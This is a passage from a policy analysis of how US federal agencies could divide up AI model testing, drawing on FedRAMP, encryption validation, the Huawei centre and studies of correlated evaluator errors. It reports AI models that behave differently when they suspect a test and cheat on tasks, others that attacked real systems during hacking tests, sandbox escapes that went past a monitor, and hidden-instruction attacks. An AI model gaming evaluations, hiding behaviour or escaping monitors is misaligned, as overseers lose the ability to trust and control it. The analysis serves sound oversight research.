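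Microsoft disputes much of this. It told ProPublica that it had provided "comprehensive documentation", and that FedRAMP had no standard for the diagrams FedRAMP kept requesting. In *Built on Trust*, the company's public reply, Microsoft vice president Lorimer (2026) calls the reporting flawed. Lorimer describes a "comprehensive and exhaustive technical review" by agencies, accredited assessors and FedRAMP, and points out that authorisations routinely come with plans for fixing leftover problems. ProPublica agrees that such conditions are common. But Lorimer doesn't address the finding that FedRAMP's second team examined only two services. The review could still have been exhaustive if the Justice Department and the assessors examined the rest, but FedRAMP exists partly to check their work.

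The assessors may not have seen everything either. A former reviewer said Coalfire and Kratos, the two firms Microsoft had hired, privately told FedRAMP they couldn't get the information they needed for a proper assessment. Kratos denies that it would approve a product it couldn't fully vet, and Coalfire declined to comment. FedRAMP had encouraged assessors to share such doubts in confidence, since they might not want to include them in a report their client was paying for.

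GSA didn't answer questions about GCC High. It defended the programme in general, saying that FedRAMP's role is to make sure agencies have enough information to make their own decisions, and "not to determine if a cloud service is secure enough". The decision is hard to defend even by that standard, because the reviewers' main complaint was that information was missing.

The spread of GCC High created the pressure to approve it. Agencies could use the product during the review, and each new user made a refusal more disruptive. More users also meant more damage if the product turned out to be insecure, so in principle the reviewers had just as much reason to become stricter. But the disruption from a refusal was certain and immediate, and officials would have to answer for it, whereas a breach might never happen.

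The same could easily happen with AI tools. Dudley (2026), in *The Federal Government Is Rushing Toward AI*, compares the cheap AI deals that companies have offered agencies with Microsoft's earlier offer of a "free" security upgrade. If the benefits agency gives every caseworker a discounted claims tool as a trial, its testers will be in the Justice Department's position by the time they finish.

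### FedRAMP 20x and the fast lane for AI

GSA announced FedRAMP 20x, a redesign of FedRAMP, in March 2025. Providers used to describe their security in long documents. Under 20x they must keep supplying measurements that software can check. GAO reports that GSA hoped to cut the time to authorisation by up to half.

The programme has become faster. FedRAMP says it issued a record 144 authorisations in fiscal 2025 and eliminated its backlog. Only the first 12 pilot authorisations under 20x date from that period, so the new method can't explain most of the increase. FedRAMP was also shrinking at the time, and now has roughly two dozen employees and a $10 million budget, its lowest in a decade. At that staffing level, 144 authorisations a year is about six per employee, including those who don't review anything. People who have worked for the programme told ProPublica that it is now little more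 than a rubber stamp. Speed alone doesn't show whether they are right, and there seems to be no public measure of how many security flaws FedRAMP misses.

AI companies got priority in August 2025, when GSA (2025) announced a faster route for chatbots that federal workers would use routinely. FedRAMP lists the conditions:

- business features such as single sign-on and control over who can do what;
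- a guarantee that what a model learns from an agency's data stays in that agency's environment unless the agency agrees otherwise;
- demand from at least five large agencies, or a recommendation from the council of federal chief information officers;
- a place in GSA's main contract catalogue;
- readiness for a 20x authorisation within two months.

None of these is about the quality of the model's answers. The demand condition is a sensible way to choose which products to review first, but it also picks the ones that will be hardest to refuse.

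FedRAMP published the full rules for 20x in June 2026. According to *FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full 'Class C' certification* (Will, 2026), the AI search company Perplexity was the first to earn a "Class C" certification under them, roughly the old "moderate" level. OpenAI's ChatGPT had a pilot certification in the same class, and nearly 100 products, including some from Anthropic, had started the process. Perplexity's announcement called the certification a step in its commitment to giving public servants "accurate SI". FedRAMP had certified how the company protects data, which has no bearing on whether its answers are accurate, but an official comparing products could take the certification as evidence of both.

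### Encryption and the long queue

The Cryptographic Module Validation Program, which NIST has run with the Canadian government since 1995, is narrower and covers only encryption components. A vendor pays an accredited laboratory to test its component against a published federal standard. The laboratory sends its report to government reviewers, who raise questions and eventually issue a certificate. Federal agencies may use only validated components to protect sensitive information, and NIST considers data behind unvalidated encryption unprotected.

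Splitting the work this way let testing grow with demand, because new laboratories could open, but government sign-off was harder to expand. Government review took months during much of the 2010s, but by 2023 and 2024 vendors and laboratories were commonly reporting waits of more than a year. (Figures vary, partly because some people count from when the vendor hires a laboratory and others from when the laboratory files its report.) A change of standard contributed to the delays. Laboratories rushed to submit products under the old standard before a deadline in April 2022, which left reviewers with a backlog of old cases while they were learning the new rules.

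While they waited, agencies could keep an older certified version, delay the purchase, or run the new version without a certificate and accept the risk. None of these options was good, and keeping the older version was sometimes more dangerous. A certificate covers a specific version, so a vendor that fixes a security hole may have to seek validation again, and an agency that follows the rule strictly then keeps the version with the hole. In January 2025 GSA issued guidance to help cloud companies deal with the requirement. According to GAO, the guidance repeats that agencies must use validated modules, though the policy also makes some allowance for patched versions of certified modules.

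NIST responded to the backlog with interim certificates, which follow a lighter review and expire sooner. It has also automated the testing of encryption algorithms. A NIST server sends the product a set of inputs and compares its outputs with the correct ones, which works well because each input has one right answer. Automating the rest of the testing has been slower because much of the evidence is documentation on the component's design and how it protects its keys.

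Automating AI tests would likewise move the queue to the people who check the test records for cheating. Central sign-off also passes on any error in the standard, as happened with a flawed random number generator.

### Britain's Huawei centre

Huawei opened its evaluation centre in Banbury, Oxfordshire, in 2010 under an agreement with the British government, which was worried about the company's growing role in the country's phone and broadband networks. Huawei owned and funded the centre. The staff held British security clearances and had access to the company's source code. An oversight board supervised the work from 2014. The head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) later chaired the board, with a Huawei executive as deputy and members from government and the telecoms operators.

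Testers paid by the vendor might favour it, so the board had the accountants Ernst & Young audit the centre's independence from Huawei every year. The audits found no major concerns, and the centre's results, which were very embarrassing for Huawei, support that conclusion.

The board's 2019 report described software for a mobile base station that contained 70 full copies of OpenSSL, a common encryption library, in four different versions. Some were old enough to have publicly known flaws. Having many copies makes repairs unreliable because an engineer who fixes one may not know about the others. The 2020 report described serious flaws in broadband equipment that forced operators to take extraordinary measures. When Huawei fixed them, it introduced another major problem. The NCSC believed that poor engineering, rather than Chinese state interference, had caused the defects.

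In its early reports, the board concluded that the arrangement sufficiently reduced the risk to national security. From 2018 it gave only "limited assurance", for two main reasons. The first was that the centre couldn't confirm that the source code it had examined was the code running in British networks. To check, engineers compile the source code themselves and see whether the result matches the installed software, but Huawei's way of building software made this impossible for most products. The second was the poor quality of Huawei's engineering. Fixing many flaws in one version gives little confidence in the next if the process that produced them hasn't changed.

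The board made clear that this verdict was not a criticism of the centre's competence, which it praised. More testers in Banbury wouldn't have solved either problem, because only Huawei could change how it wrote and built its software.

The first problem is worse for an agency that reaches a model over the internet, because the agency can't see whether its caseworkers are using the version that CAISI or GSA tested, and the developer can change the model overnight. If the agency runs its own copy, the developer can supply a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and the agency can check that it matches the fingerprint of the tested version. This check wouldn't cover anything the vendor had added to the model. The second problem also arises with AI, since a developer that patches individual bad answers may leave the training that produced them unchanged.

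In July 2020 the British government ordered operators to remove Huawei's equipment from 5G networks by the end of 2027. American sanctions, rather than the test results, prompted the order. The sanctions had cut Huawei off from many of its usual chips and design tools, and the NCSC no longer thought it could manage the risk of products built with replacements.

### Comparing the three

| | FedRAMP | Encryption validation | Huawei centre |
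|---|---|---|---|
| Delay | Nearly five years for GCC High, much less for many others | Months at first, later more than a year | Testing continued while networks used the equipment |
| Depth | Mostly a review of other people's evidence | Thorough tests of one component | Years of work on source code |
| Reuse | About five large agencies per service in 2023 | Any agency that buys the component | British operators with the same equipment |
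| Pressure to approve | Strong once agencies depend on a product | Mostly pressure to clear the queue | Weaker, because the board could report doubts without ordering removal |

The Huawei centre could test in depth because it concentrated on a single company. A central AI service could give similar scrutiny to the three or four developers whose models agencies use most, but not to every product built on those models. FedRAMP covers hundreds of products with a small staff because it relies on assessors and sponsoring agencies, and when their information is incomplete, FedRAMP's may be too.

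The way each body reported its results also affected the pressure on it. FedRAMP had to authorise GCC High or refuse it, and its doubts went into a cover report that the public couldn't read. The Huawei board could publish "limited assurance" year after year while operators went on using the equipment. Operators and ministers had to decide what to do, but they knew what the testers thought. When dozens of agencies already use a model, testers will probably find it easier to state limited confidence publicly than to refuse the model when the results justify it.

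All three precedents make the case for central AI testing look stronger than it is, because their results were easier to reuse across agencies. An encryption component that works correctly at the Treasury will work correctly at the benefits agency, and a data centre's locks don't depend on what its customers store there. An AI system's accuracy can change from one place to the next, as hospitals found with the sepsis model, so an agency can reuse much less of a central test result. Models also change too often for certification to keep up. If certification took a year and the developer updated the model every three months, the certified version would be four updates old by the time the certificate was issued. Faster monitoring, like that in FedRAMP 20x, could detect the changes, but each agency would still have to rerun its own test cases.

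## What happens when the only evaluator misses a flaw?

When an agency reuses a central test result, it also inherits any flaw the testers missed. Suppose a central service tests the model behind the benefits agency's claims tool and reports that the model ignores instructions hidden in documents. The testers hid instructions in the main text but never tried footnotes, where the model does follow them. If 24 agencies rely on the report, all 24 have the flaw, and anyone who discovers it at one agency can try the same attack at the other 23.

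Separate testing wouldn't necessarily leave fewer agencies exposed on average. Suppose every evaluator, central or in-house, misses 14% of flaws. With one central evaluator, there is a 14% chance that all 24 agencies are exposed to a given flaw and an 86% chance that none are, for an average of 3.4. If 24 in-house teams each test the model and their misses are independent, the average is also 3.4. But the chance that all 24 miss the flaw is practically zero, while the chance that at least one does is 97%.

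The central service therefore does worse only when 24 failures at once cause more harm than the same number spread over time. That is true of the footnote trick, because one attacker could use it everywhere in the same week, and agencies that might have lent each other staff would all need help at once. A more skilled central evaluator can make up for some of this. If it missed only 5% of flaws, an average of 1.2 agencies would be exposed. If it keeps a list of the agencies that relied on each result, it can also correct a mistake quickly by sending them all one notice.

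An evaluator can also fail by stopping work. In August 2026, UK AISI reported that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had acted against real people, and it paused its riskiest cyber evaluations. It could not resume most of its testing until around the start of October, according to UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). The White House caused a similar failure when it halted CAISI's model reviews, because agencies had no other public source of reviews.

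### A flaw in the standard

Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers for encryption, shows how far a mistake made centrally can spread. Encryption depends on numbers that outsiders can't predict, so a weak generator can make an otherwise secure product insecure. In 2006 NIST published this method as one of four it recommended for government use.

In 2007 two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out that whoever chose two of the method's constants could have kept a secret number that would let them predict the generator's future output after seeing about 32 bytes of it. The constants had come from the NSA. Nobody has shown publicly that the NSA kept such a number, but documents that Edward Snowden leaked in 2013 made a deliberate backdoor seem likely. NIST then advised people to stop using the method and withdrew it in 2014.

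Many people used the weak generator without choosing it, because from 2004 to 2013 it was the default in BSAFE, a popular encryption toolkit from RSA Security.

NIST's validation programme couldn't catch the flaw because its laboratories checked whether each product followed the standard, and the flaw was in the standard itself. More laboratories doing the same check would also have passed the products. Validation also hindered a repair. The developers of the OpenSSL encryption library knew about the warning and wanted to generate their own constants, which the standard allowed, but learned that they needed the original ones to pass validation. Their version passed, but in 2013 they discovered that it contained a bug that stopped the generator from working at all, so presumably nobody had been using it.

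The damage was limited because NIST had approved three other generators, and most developers preferred one of those because Dual_EC_DRBG was slow. If every agency had to use a single AI test suite, agencies would have no such alternative.

### Why a second test helps less than it seems

A second evaluator could catch some of the flaws the first one misses. If each misses 14% of flaws and their misses are independent, both will miss about 2% of flaws (14% of 14%). The real share is probably higher, because some flaws are harder for everyone to find.

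Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, worked out how much difference this makes. They studied a way to make software more reliable in which several teams write the same program and the versions vote on each answer. The same mathematics applies if evaluators replace the programs and flaws replace the inputs on which programs fail.

Let *m* be the chance that an evaluator misses a particular flaw. It is low for a flaw that almost anyone would catch and high for one that hardly anyone would. The overall miss rate, *p*, is the average of *m* over all flaws. Now choose two evaluators at random from a group with similar training and methods, and have them work without any contact. For one particular flaw:

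chance that both miss it = m × m = m²

For flaws in general, the chance is the average of m². The variance of *m*, which measures how much *m* differs from flaw to flaw, is the average of (m − p)². Multiplying this out, and remembering that the average of *m* is *p*, gives:

variance = average of m² − 2p × p + p² = average of m² − p²

Moving p² to the other side gives the result:

chance that both miss = p² + variance

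If one evaluator misses a flaw with average probability p, the chance that two similar evaluators both miss it is p² plus the variance in how likely each flaw is to be missed. A variance can't be negative, so the pair never does better than p² on average. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the pair matches p² only if every flaw is equally hard to find. Keeping the evaluators in separate buildings and preventing them from speaking doesn't help with this, because the same flaws can still be hard for both to find.

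Suppose there are 1,000 flaws. Evaluators miss each of 900 easy ones 5% of the time and each of 100 hard ones 95% of the time. One evaluator misses 45 easy flaws and 95 hard ones on average, which is 140, or 14%. Two similar evaluators jointly miss about 2 easy flaws and 90 hard ones:

0.9 × 0.05² + 0.1 × 0.95² = 0.0925, or 9.25%

The second evaluator would catch about 48 of the 140 flaws that the first one missed. An official who assumed that misses were independent would expect it to catch about 120, because both evaluators would then miss 0.14², or 1.96%, of all flaws.

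Further evaluators add even less. A third would reduce the number of flaws that all of them miss from 93 to 86. If 24 similar teams each ran a full test of the same model, they would still all miss 29 of the 1,000 flaws.

Majority voting increases the number of missed flaws. Three evaluators miss 106 flaws if at least two of them must find a flaw to confirm it, compared with 86 if one finding is enough, because when a flaw is hard to find, the only evaluator who finds it is usually outvoted. Acting on a single finding causes more false alarms, so someone has to check each finding before an agency switches anything off.

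### Evaluators with different weaknesses

Two evaluators do much better if they find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the model to teams that use different methods. If the two evaluators' miss rates are p₁ and p₂, the result becomes:

chance that both miss = p₁ × p₂ + covariance

The covariance is positive if flaws that are hard for one evaluator tend to be hard for the other, and negative if they tend to be easy for the other. In the table, each evaluator alone still misses 14% of flaws.

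| Evaluators | Flaws missed, out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| One | 140 |
| Two similar ones | 93 |
| Two that share half of their hard flaws | 52 |
| Two whose misses are independent | 20 |
| Two that share none of their hard flaws | 12 |

The last pair together misses 1.15% of flaws, fewer than it would if the misses were independent, because each evaluator is good at finding the flaws the other tends to miss. Few real pairs will complement each other this well.

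In this model, a mediocre evaluator can also be a better second choice than an excellent one. Suppose the benefits agency's own testers miss 40% of flaws, whether or not the central service finds them hard. Together they would miss 40% of the 14% that the central service misses, or 56 flaws in 1,000. Adding a second central service with the same skill and training instead would leave 93 undetected. The assumption is generous to the agency, because its testers would probably find a deceptive AI model as hard to catch as the central service does. But they have the claim forms and know the rules, so many flaws that are hard for the central service should be easy for them.

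### Twenty-seven versions of one program

None of this shows how much difficulty varies. John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in 1984 by having students separately write the same program, which read simulated radar signals and decided whether to launch a missile interceptor. They report in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* that 27 students took part, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine. The students worked from one specification and were told not to discuss it with each other.

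Each program first had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million test cases and compared the answers with those of a reference program already tested on several million cases. The students' programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on about 1% of cases.

But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 cases. If failures had been independent, the programs' individual failure rates would have produced about 127 such cases, a tenth as many. In two cases, eight programs failed together. One Virginia program failed on 323 cases, and one Irvine program failed on the same 323 cases.

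About half of the faults the researchers found were in more than one program. For example, four students compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves. This is correct in theory but goes wrong in borderline cases because computers round numbers. Even the student with the most experience of this kind of software made several of the same mistakes as others.

The experiment used short programs, one problem and mostly inexperienced programmers, and Knight and Leveson warned that the result might not extend to other software. They concluded only that extra versions may help less than the theory of independent failures predicts, not that they are useless. Testing also differs from programming because testers look for other people's mistakes. But testers who have read the same papers and learned the same attacks could easily overlook the same unusual attack.

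### Do AI models share mistakes?

Testers often use one model to mark another's answers, so it matters whether models make the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Picking at random from the three wrong options would have led them to agree a third of the time. In a larger collection of 349 models, with more options per question, they agreed 42% of the time, compared with 13% expected from random picks.

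Random guessing is a weak baseline because one wrong option is often more tempting than the others. The answer key may also contain errors, in which case two models that agree could both be right. Still, someone who checks a model by asking a second one will notice a problem only if the two disagree, so on questions like these they would miss about 60% of the errors that both models made.

Buying the second model from a different company may not solve this. Models from the same company made more similar mistakes, but so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to more than 99% of the questions they both missed, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two.

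They also simulated hiring, with models ranking job applicants and each firm interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms ranked people at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm picked one of the models at random, about 20% got none. Much of this increase is reasonable, because a poor candidate should do badly everywhere. But someone whom the models misjudge has few other places to apply. A disabled person who deals with a benefits agency, a tax office and a housing authority could be misjudged three times if all three bodies' tools misread the same medical history.

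Similar models also mark each other too generously. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, had nine models mark the written answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models whose answers resembled their own, with an average correlation of 0.84, where 1 is a perfect match. Accuracy explains part of this, since accurate models resemble accurate judges and deserve higher marks. But after the researchers allowed for accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge.

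In one of their examples, a judge from the Chinese company Alibaba's Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model as 71% correct and a model from Meta as 67% correct. On a multiple-choice version of the questions, which had an answer key, the smaller Qwen model scored 41% and Meta's scored 51%. If GSA used a judge like this to rank models on USAi, every agency could prefer the worse model.

Like Kim and colleagues, Goel and colleagues found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Both teams tested models that are now at least two generations old. Newer judges may well be fairer, though this trend gives no reason to expect it. Kim and colleagues recommend using known correct answers to check how accurately a judge marks each particular model.

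### When a model recognises the test

Some flaws may be hard for every evaluator to find because the model behaves differently when it is being watched. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor were weakening. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind it, adds that some were weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. In 96% of runs of one pre-release test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it might be under evaluation, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026).

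If a model recognises a shared test and behaves better than usual, every agency gets the same false reassurance. This becomes more likely as more agencies rely on the same scenarios, because information about them is more likely to end up in a developer's training data. Among 24 different tests, a few would probably be realistic enough to reveal the model's usual behaviour, but the variety wouldn't help if they all looked artificial.

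The 96% figure doesn't prove that this is happening. It comes from one model in one test, and considering the possibility of being tested is different from believing it. The figure also doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 can tell a test from real work, because the model might consider that possibility just as often during real work.

A model that suspects it is being tested does not always behave differently. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models' behaviour in OpenAI's safety tests with their behaviour in similar real situations. All six did worse in the tests, whereas a model trying to look safe would be expected to do better. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference. Telling it what the test was measuring did, and giving it a false explanation moved its score in the other direction.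 A model that wrongly guesses a test's purpose may therefore look more dangerous than it is, and agencies that share the test could all reject a good model.

Some evidence points the other way. In peralice's *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (2026), a researcher gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that it could complete by cheating. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in 7% after the researcher added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring how agents behave. The previous version, Fable 5.1, cheated in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one task, and peralice calls it very tentative. The added line also told the model what the benchmark measured, so the result fits OpenAI's finding fairly well.

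cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that Anthropic's Mythos 5.2 scored high on awareness of being tested in 43% of the transcripts from one audit, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. Anthropic counts a score as high only if the awareness is connected to a choice the model made, but it gave little or no estimate of how those choices changed, or whether they got better or worse. An agency would need that information to know how far to discount a good result.

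Bad results need less discounting. UK AISI's researchers investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had tried to attack real people during the test that led to the pause. In simulated reruns, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even if the model seems to think that nothing is real. A vendor's claim that the model "knew it was a test" is therefore a weak reason to dismiss a failed test.

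Testers can also make their tests more realistic. The AI Security Institute built a simulated workplace in which a model acts as a coding assistant inside an AI company, and models raised the possibility of a test much less often there than in a standard setup. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) reports that models couldn't reliably tell the institute's scenarios from records of real use, though some could when prompted to try. Those models included Claude Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, which are well behind current models, so the scenarios may no longer be convincing.

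The benefits agency has an advantage here because it can run old claims through the live system in their usual format. The model then has few clues, other than the dates, that it is being tested. A central service would have to imitate the agency's work without ever having done it.

Monitoring a model in real use is another way to catch flaws that the evaluator missed. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes combining fixed tests, monitoring, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour, because each method has its own shortcomings. Since the methods are so different, the covariance between their failures, in Littlewood and Miller's terms, should be fairly low.

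But the monitor is often another AI model, and it can miss things too. In UK AISI's simulations, researchers told models to escape from a sandbox, a closed environment that limits what a program can reach. A monitor watched their actions but not their written reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that in the least protected sandbox, 45% of Mythos 5.2's attempts succeeded without setting off an alarm, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The 45% excludes the 64% of runs in which the model refused to try, so undetected escapes made up about 16% of all runs. The researchers had also switched off the model's safeguards. Even so, if every agency bought the same monitor, they would all miss the same escapes.

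### Would separate agencies really have separate blind spots?

The case for many testers assumes that they would miss different flaws. Agencies could easily have separate teams, separate budgets and the same blind spots, because they may share:

- a benchmark, in which case the second agency to run it on the same model learns almost nothing new;
- a contractor, which may reuse one test setup for all its clients;
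- an AI judge, which will make the same marking errors wherever it is used.

Suppose 24 agencies each commission a test, but they share three contractors, and each contractor runs the same test for every client. The government would then be paying for 24 tests but getting only three different ones. In the earlier example, the three contractors would jointly miss 86 flaws in 1,000, compared with 29 for 24 teams that did their own testing. If all the agencies hired the same contractor, they would miss 140, as many as a single central service would, at a much higher cost.

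Something similar has already happened to the AI developer Anthropic. Between July and September 2026, it disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during hacking tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the same outside partner built all the tests involved. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the internet. Several Claude models took the partner's tests, but even using a different model in each test would not have protected against a mistake in the setup.

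The aftermath is also a good argument for having a second reviewer. Anthropic first used AI agents to search about 141,000 transcripts, but the search missed a set of tests that also had internet access. Staff found that set, which contained the fourth incident, while preparing files for METR, an independent evaluator. A much wider search, of about 481 million transcripts, then found nothing else as serious. Preparing the files for an outsider was enough to make Anthropic look again, so METR didn't have to find the missing incident itself.

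### Findings that nobody shares

Teams with different blind spots protect each other only if they share what they find. In the example with 24 similar teams, each has a 5% chance of finding a hard flaw, so there is a 71% chance that at least one does. If that team tells the other agencies, all 24 are protected. If it only changes its own agency's settings, the discovery doesn't help the others. Across all flaws, sharing reduces the average number of exposed agencies to 0.7, from 3.4 without sharing, which is the same as with one central evaluator.

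An agency that finds a flaw has several reasons not to report it. A report takes time to write and may embarrass the official who bought the tool, and the vendor may blame the agency's setup. Because USAi keeps separate records, GSA also won't learn of the problem automatically. Even when an agency does report a flaw, it may need to describe it in more general terms. "Misreads form 12B" is of little use to an agency without that form unless the testers explain that the model confuses two columns in a table.

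Someone also has to be able to act on the finding. Shumow and Ferguson published their warning about Dual_EC_DRBG in 2007, but they had no power over the standard, and NIST kept recommending the method for another six years. FedRAMP's reviewers knew they lacked basic information about GCC High, and the programme authorised it anyway. In both cases, another tester would probably have produced only another warning.

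Adding evaluators can increase the number of missed flaws if each relies on the others to be careful. Suppose two similar evaluators each know that the other will check the same model, and they relax enough to miss 25% of the easy flaws instead of 5%. Together they would miss 147 flaws in 1,000, slightly more than one careful evaluator would miss alone. An agency that has just read a favourable central report is especially likely to relax, so it would do better to finish its own tests before reading the report.

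## How could the work be divided, and what has been proposed?

There are four main ways to divide the work. A central service can test models while agencies test their own uses, a hub can lend its experts to agencies, different agencies can take charge of different subjects, or a second evaluator can check the central one.

### Who supports each design

Current US policy is closest to a design in which a central service tests the model and each agency then tests its own use of it. The Action Plan splits the work roughly this way, and CAISI's agreement with GSA is meant to make the agencies' testing easier. Huang wanted a larger central role, with a federal testbed for models that agencies buy to serve the public, which would also help researchers and developers learn how to build tests. The hardest part of the two-stage design is the handover, because the agency has to understand what the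 central service did and the central service has to know who is using which version.

A lending hub would employ the experts and send them to agencies for a few months at a time. The Action Plan's scheme for lending AI specialists is a version of this. A borrowed tester could sit with the benefits agency's caseworkers and build a test from real claims, which a central service couldn't easily do. However, the tester may leave shortly before an update that needs testing.

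Lending people from outside government also raises the legal question of what work they may do. The draft Great American AI Act is a broad package from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*, it would require both the agency's head and the contractor, consultant or fellow to certify that the outsider won't perform "inherently governmental functions". An outsider could presumably measure the claims tool's error rate but not accept the risk. That limit seems right, though requiring the agency's head to certify every contractor may cause delays.

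Dividing the work by subject would give nuclear questions to the Energy Department and hacking to the NSA and CISA, much as TRAINS and the June order already do. Before either existed, the *TEST AI Act One Pager* (2023) from Sen. Luján's office argued that Energy had the strongest technical expertise in AI of any federal agency, through its national laboratories, and proposed that it build testbeds with NIST. Luján represents New Mexico, which has two of the largest laboratories, but Energy does have computers and weapons scientists that NIST lacks.

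Someone has to pay for the laboratories' time. The Great American AI Act would require reimbursement for their testbed work unless the Commerce Secretary waived the charge. This design also leaves no department clearly responsible for testing whether models deceive users or invent diagnoses.

The last design adds a second evaluator that uses different methods. For example, if CAISI relied mainly on automated attacks, the second evaluator could study records of real use. UK AISI already does some of this for American models, though it has no official role as a second evaluator. UK AISI has an agreement with CAISI to share research and testing, according to Transformer. But a foreign evaluator can lose access, as UK AISI did for 17 days in September.

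Many groups want independent evaluation, but usually of developers rather than of the government's testers. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined other organisations in asking Senate leaders for audits that are "both mandatory and conducted independently". *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House's task force on AI, the SI Force, has told developers of the most advanced models to hire external safety auditors by December 31. These auditors could catch problems that CAISI misses, but their findings would help the government only if CAISI and the agencies saw their reports.

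People also disagree about whether private firms should do this work. Andrew Freedman, co-founder of the AI policy group Fathom, called for "a competitive market of independent verifiers" in a statement published by Capitol Releases. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so government assessment could be faster and more independent than a new private industry. Private verifiers could be less independent because upsetting one developer could lose them a fifth of their market. The Federation of American Scientists' proposed clearinghouse would reduce the pressure to please developers by having a neutral body assign auditors to audits.

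### What happens when the vendor updates the model?

Suppose an agency relies on a central test of the model behind its claims tool, plus its own evaluation of how the model performs in that tool. On March 1, the developer releases a new version of the model. The developer will switch off the old version on March 31.

The developer should tell the central service, the vendor and the benefits agency about the change before it takes effect, and identify the new version precisely. Current rules require much less. GSA's clause requires contractors to report a change only if it makes the model materially worse, and gives them seven days to do so. The July version of Trahan and Obernolte's FRONTIER Act would have made developers publish a report when they deployed a "substantially modified" frontier model, according to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (2026). That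 would help with large updates, but a small one could still reach caseworkers without anyone at the agency knowing. The vendor can also change its own instructions to the model, which the central service has never seen.

Next, the central service reruns the tests that every agency can use, such as tests of whether the model follows hidden instructions, deceives users or leaks private information. It can run the automated tests on both the old and new versions, and use expert red-teaming only for new abilities and results that have got worse. Some of the questions should be new, in case the developer has trained the model on the old ones.

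If the central tests take 14 days and the agency's take 10, only six days remain before the old version disappears. A one-week queue at the central service would make the agency a day late, and a slow report from the vendor could delay it by another week. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that requiring CAISI to test models before release would be effective only if CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up.

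The agency needs more than a pass mark from the central service. A useful report would include:

- the exact version, the number of runs and the token limit;
- both versions' scores, with margins of error;
- examples of failures;
- anything important that the testers didn't try.

If the report shows that the testers never hid instructions in footnotes, the agency can run that test itself. But the agency may not get the report. Under the AI Security and Innovation Act, a US House of Representatives bill, evaluations would be voluntary for developers and confidential, according to a summary of the bill. CAISI could share unpublished results with agencies, but only if the terms of the evaluation allowed it.

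The benefits agency then runs both versions on 500 old claims whose right answers it knows. Suppose each version gets 15 wrong, but the new one fixes nine of the old version's errors and makes nine new ones, eight of them in claims that involve psychiatric evidence. The agency would notice this only by comparing the versions claim by claim. Caseworkers would need to examine only the 18 claims whose results changed.

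The agency also has to check that the search function still finds the right file, that the new version hasn't gained permissions, and that caseworkers can still spot a bad summary. An agency with no testers left will probably skip these checks and file the central report.

If the results are bad, the official who accepts the risk can refuse the update or switch off the tool, and GSA's clause lets the government suspend a model at any time. CAISI can't order the agency to stop using the tool. Refusing an update helps little if the old version is no longer available, so the contract needs a term that keeps the old version running until the agency has finished testing.

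Suppose the agency accepts the update. In April, a caseworker finds that the tool sometimes attributes a relative's illness to the claimant. The agency can't send real medical records around the government, so its testers write a fictional letter that causes the same error and send it to the central service with the version number. The central testers confirm that the fault is in the model and warn every agency using it, since a veterans' hospital, for example, could easily have the same problem.

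Under current rules, this warning would depend on the goodwill of the person who found the fault. None of the proposed incident rules would clearly cover it either. The Great American AI Act would require developers to report a "critical safety incident" to CAISI within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone faced an imminent risk of death or serious injury, but a muddled family history is unlikely to count. President Trump's June order created a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities (Roll Call, *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI*, 2026). The closest proposal is a separate bill that the House science committee approved in June (Roll Call covered the vote). It would set up a NIST programme to track flaws in AI, but reporting would be voluntary for agencies.

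### How do the designs compare?

The ratings below are judgements and assume that each design gets enough money to operate. A government could also combine the designs. For example, a central service could lend testers to agencies between model releases.

| | Central model test, then agency test | Lending hub | Lead agencies by subject | Central service with a second evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
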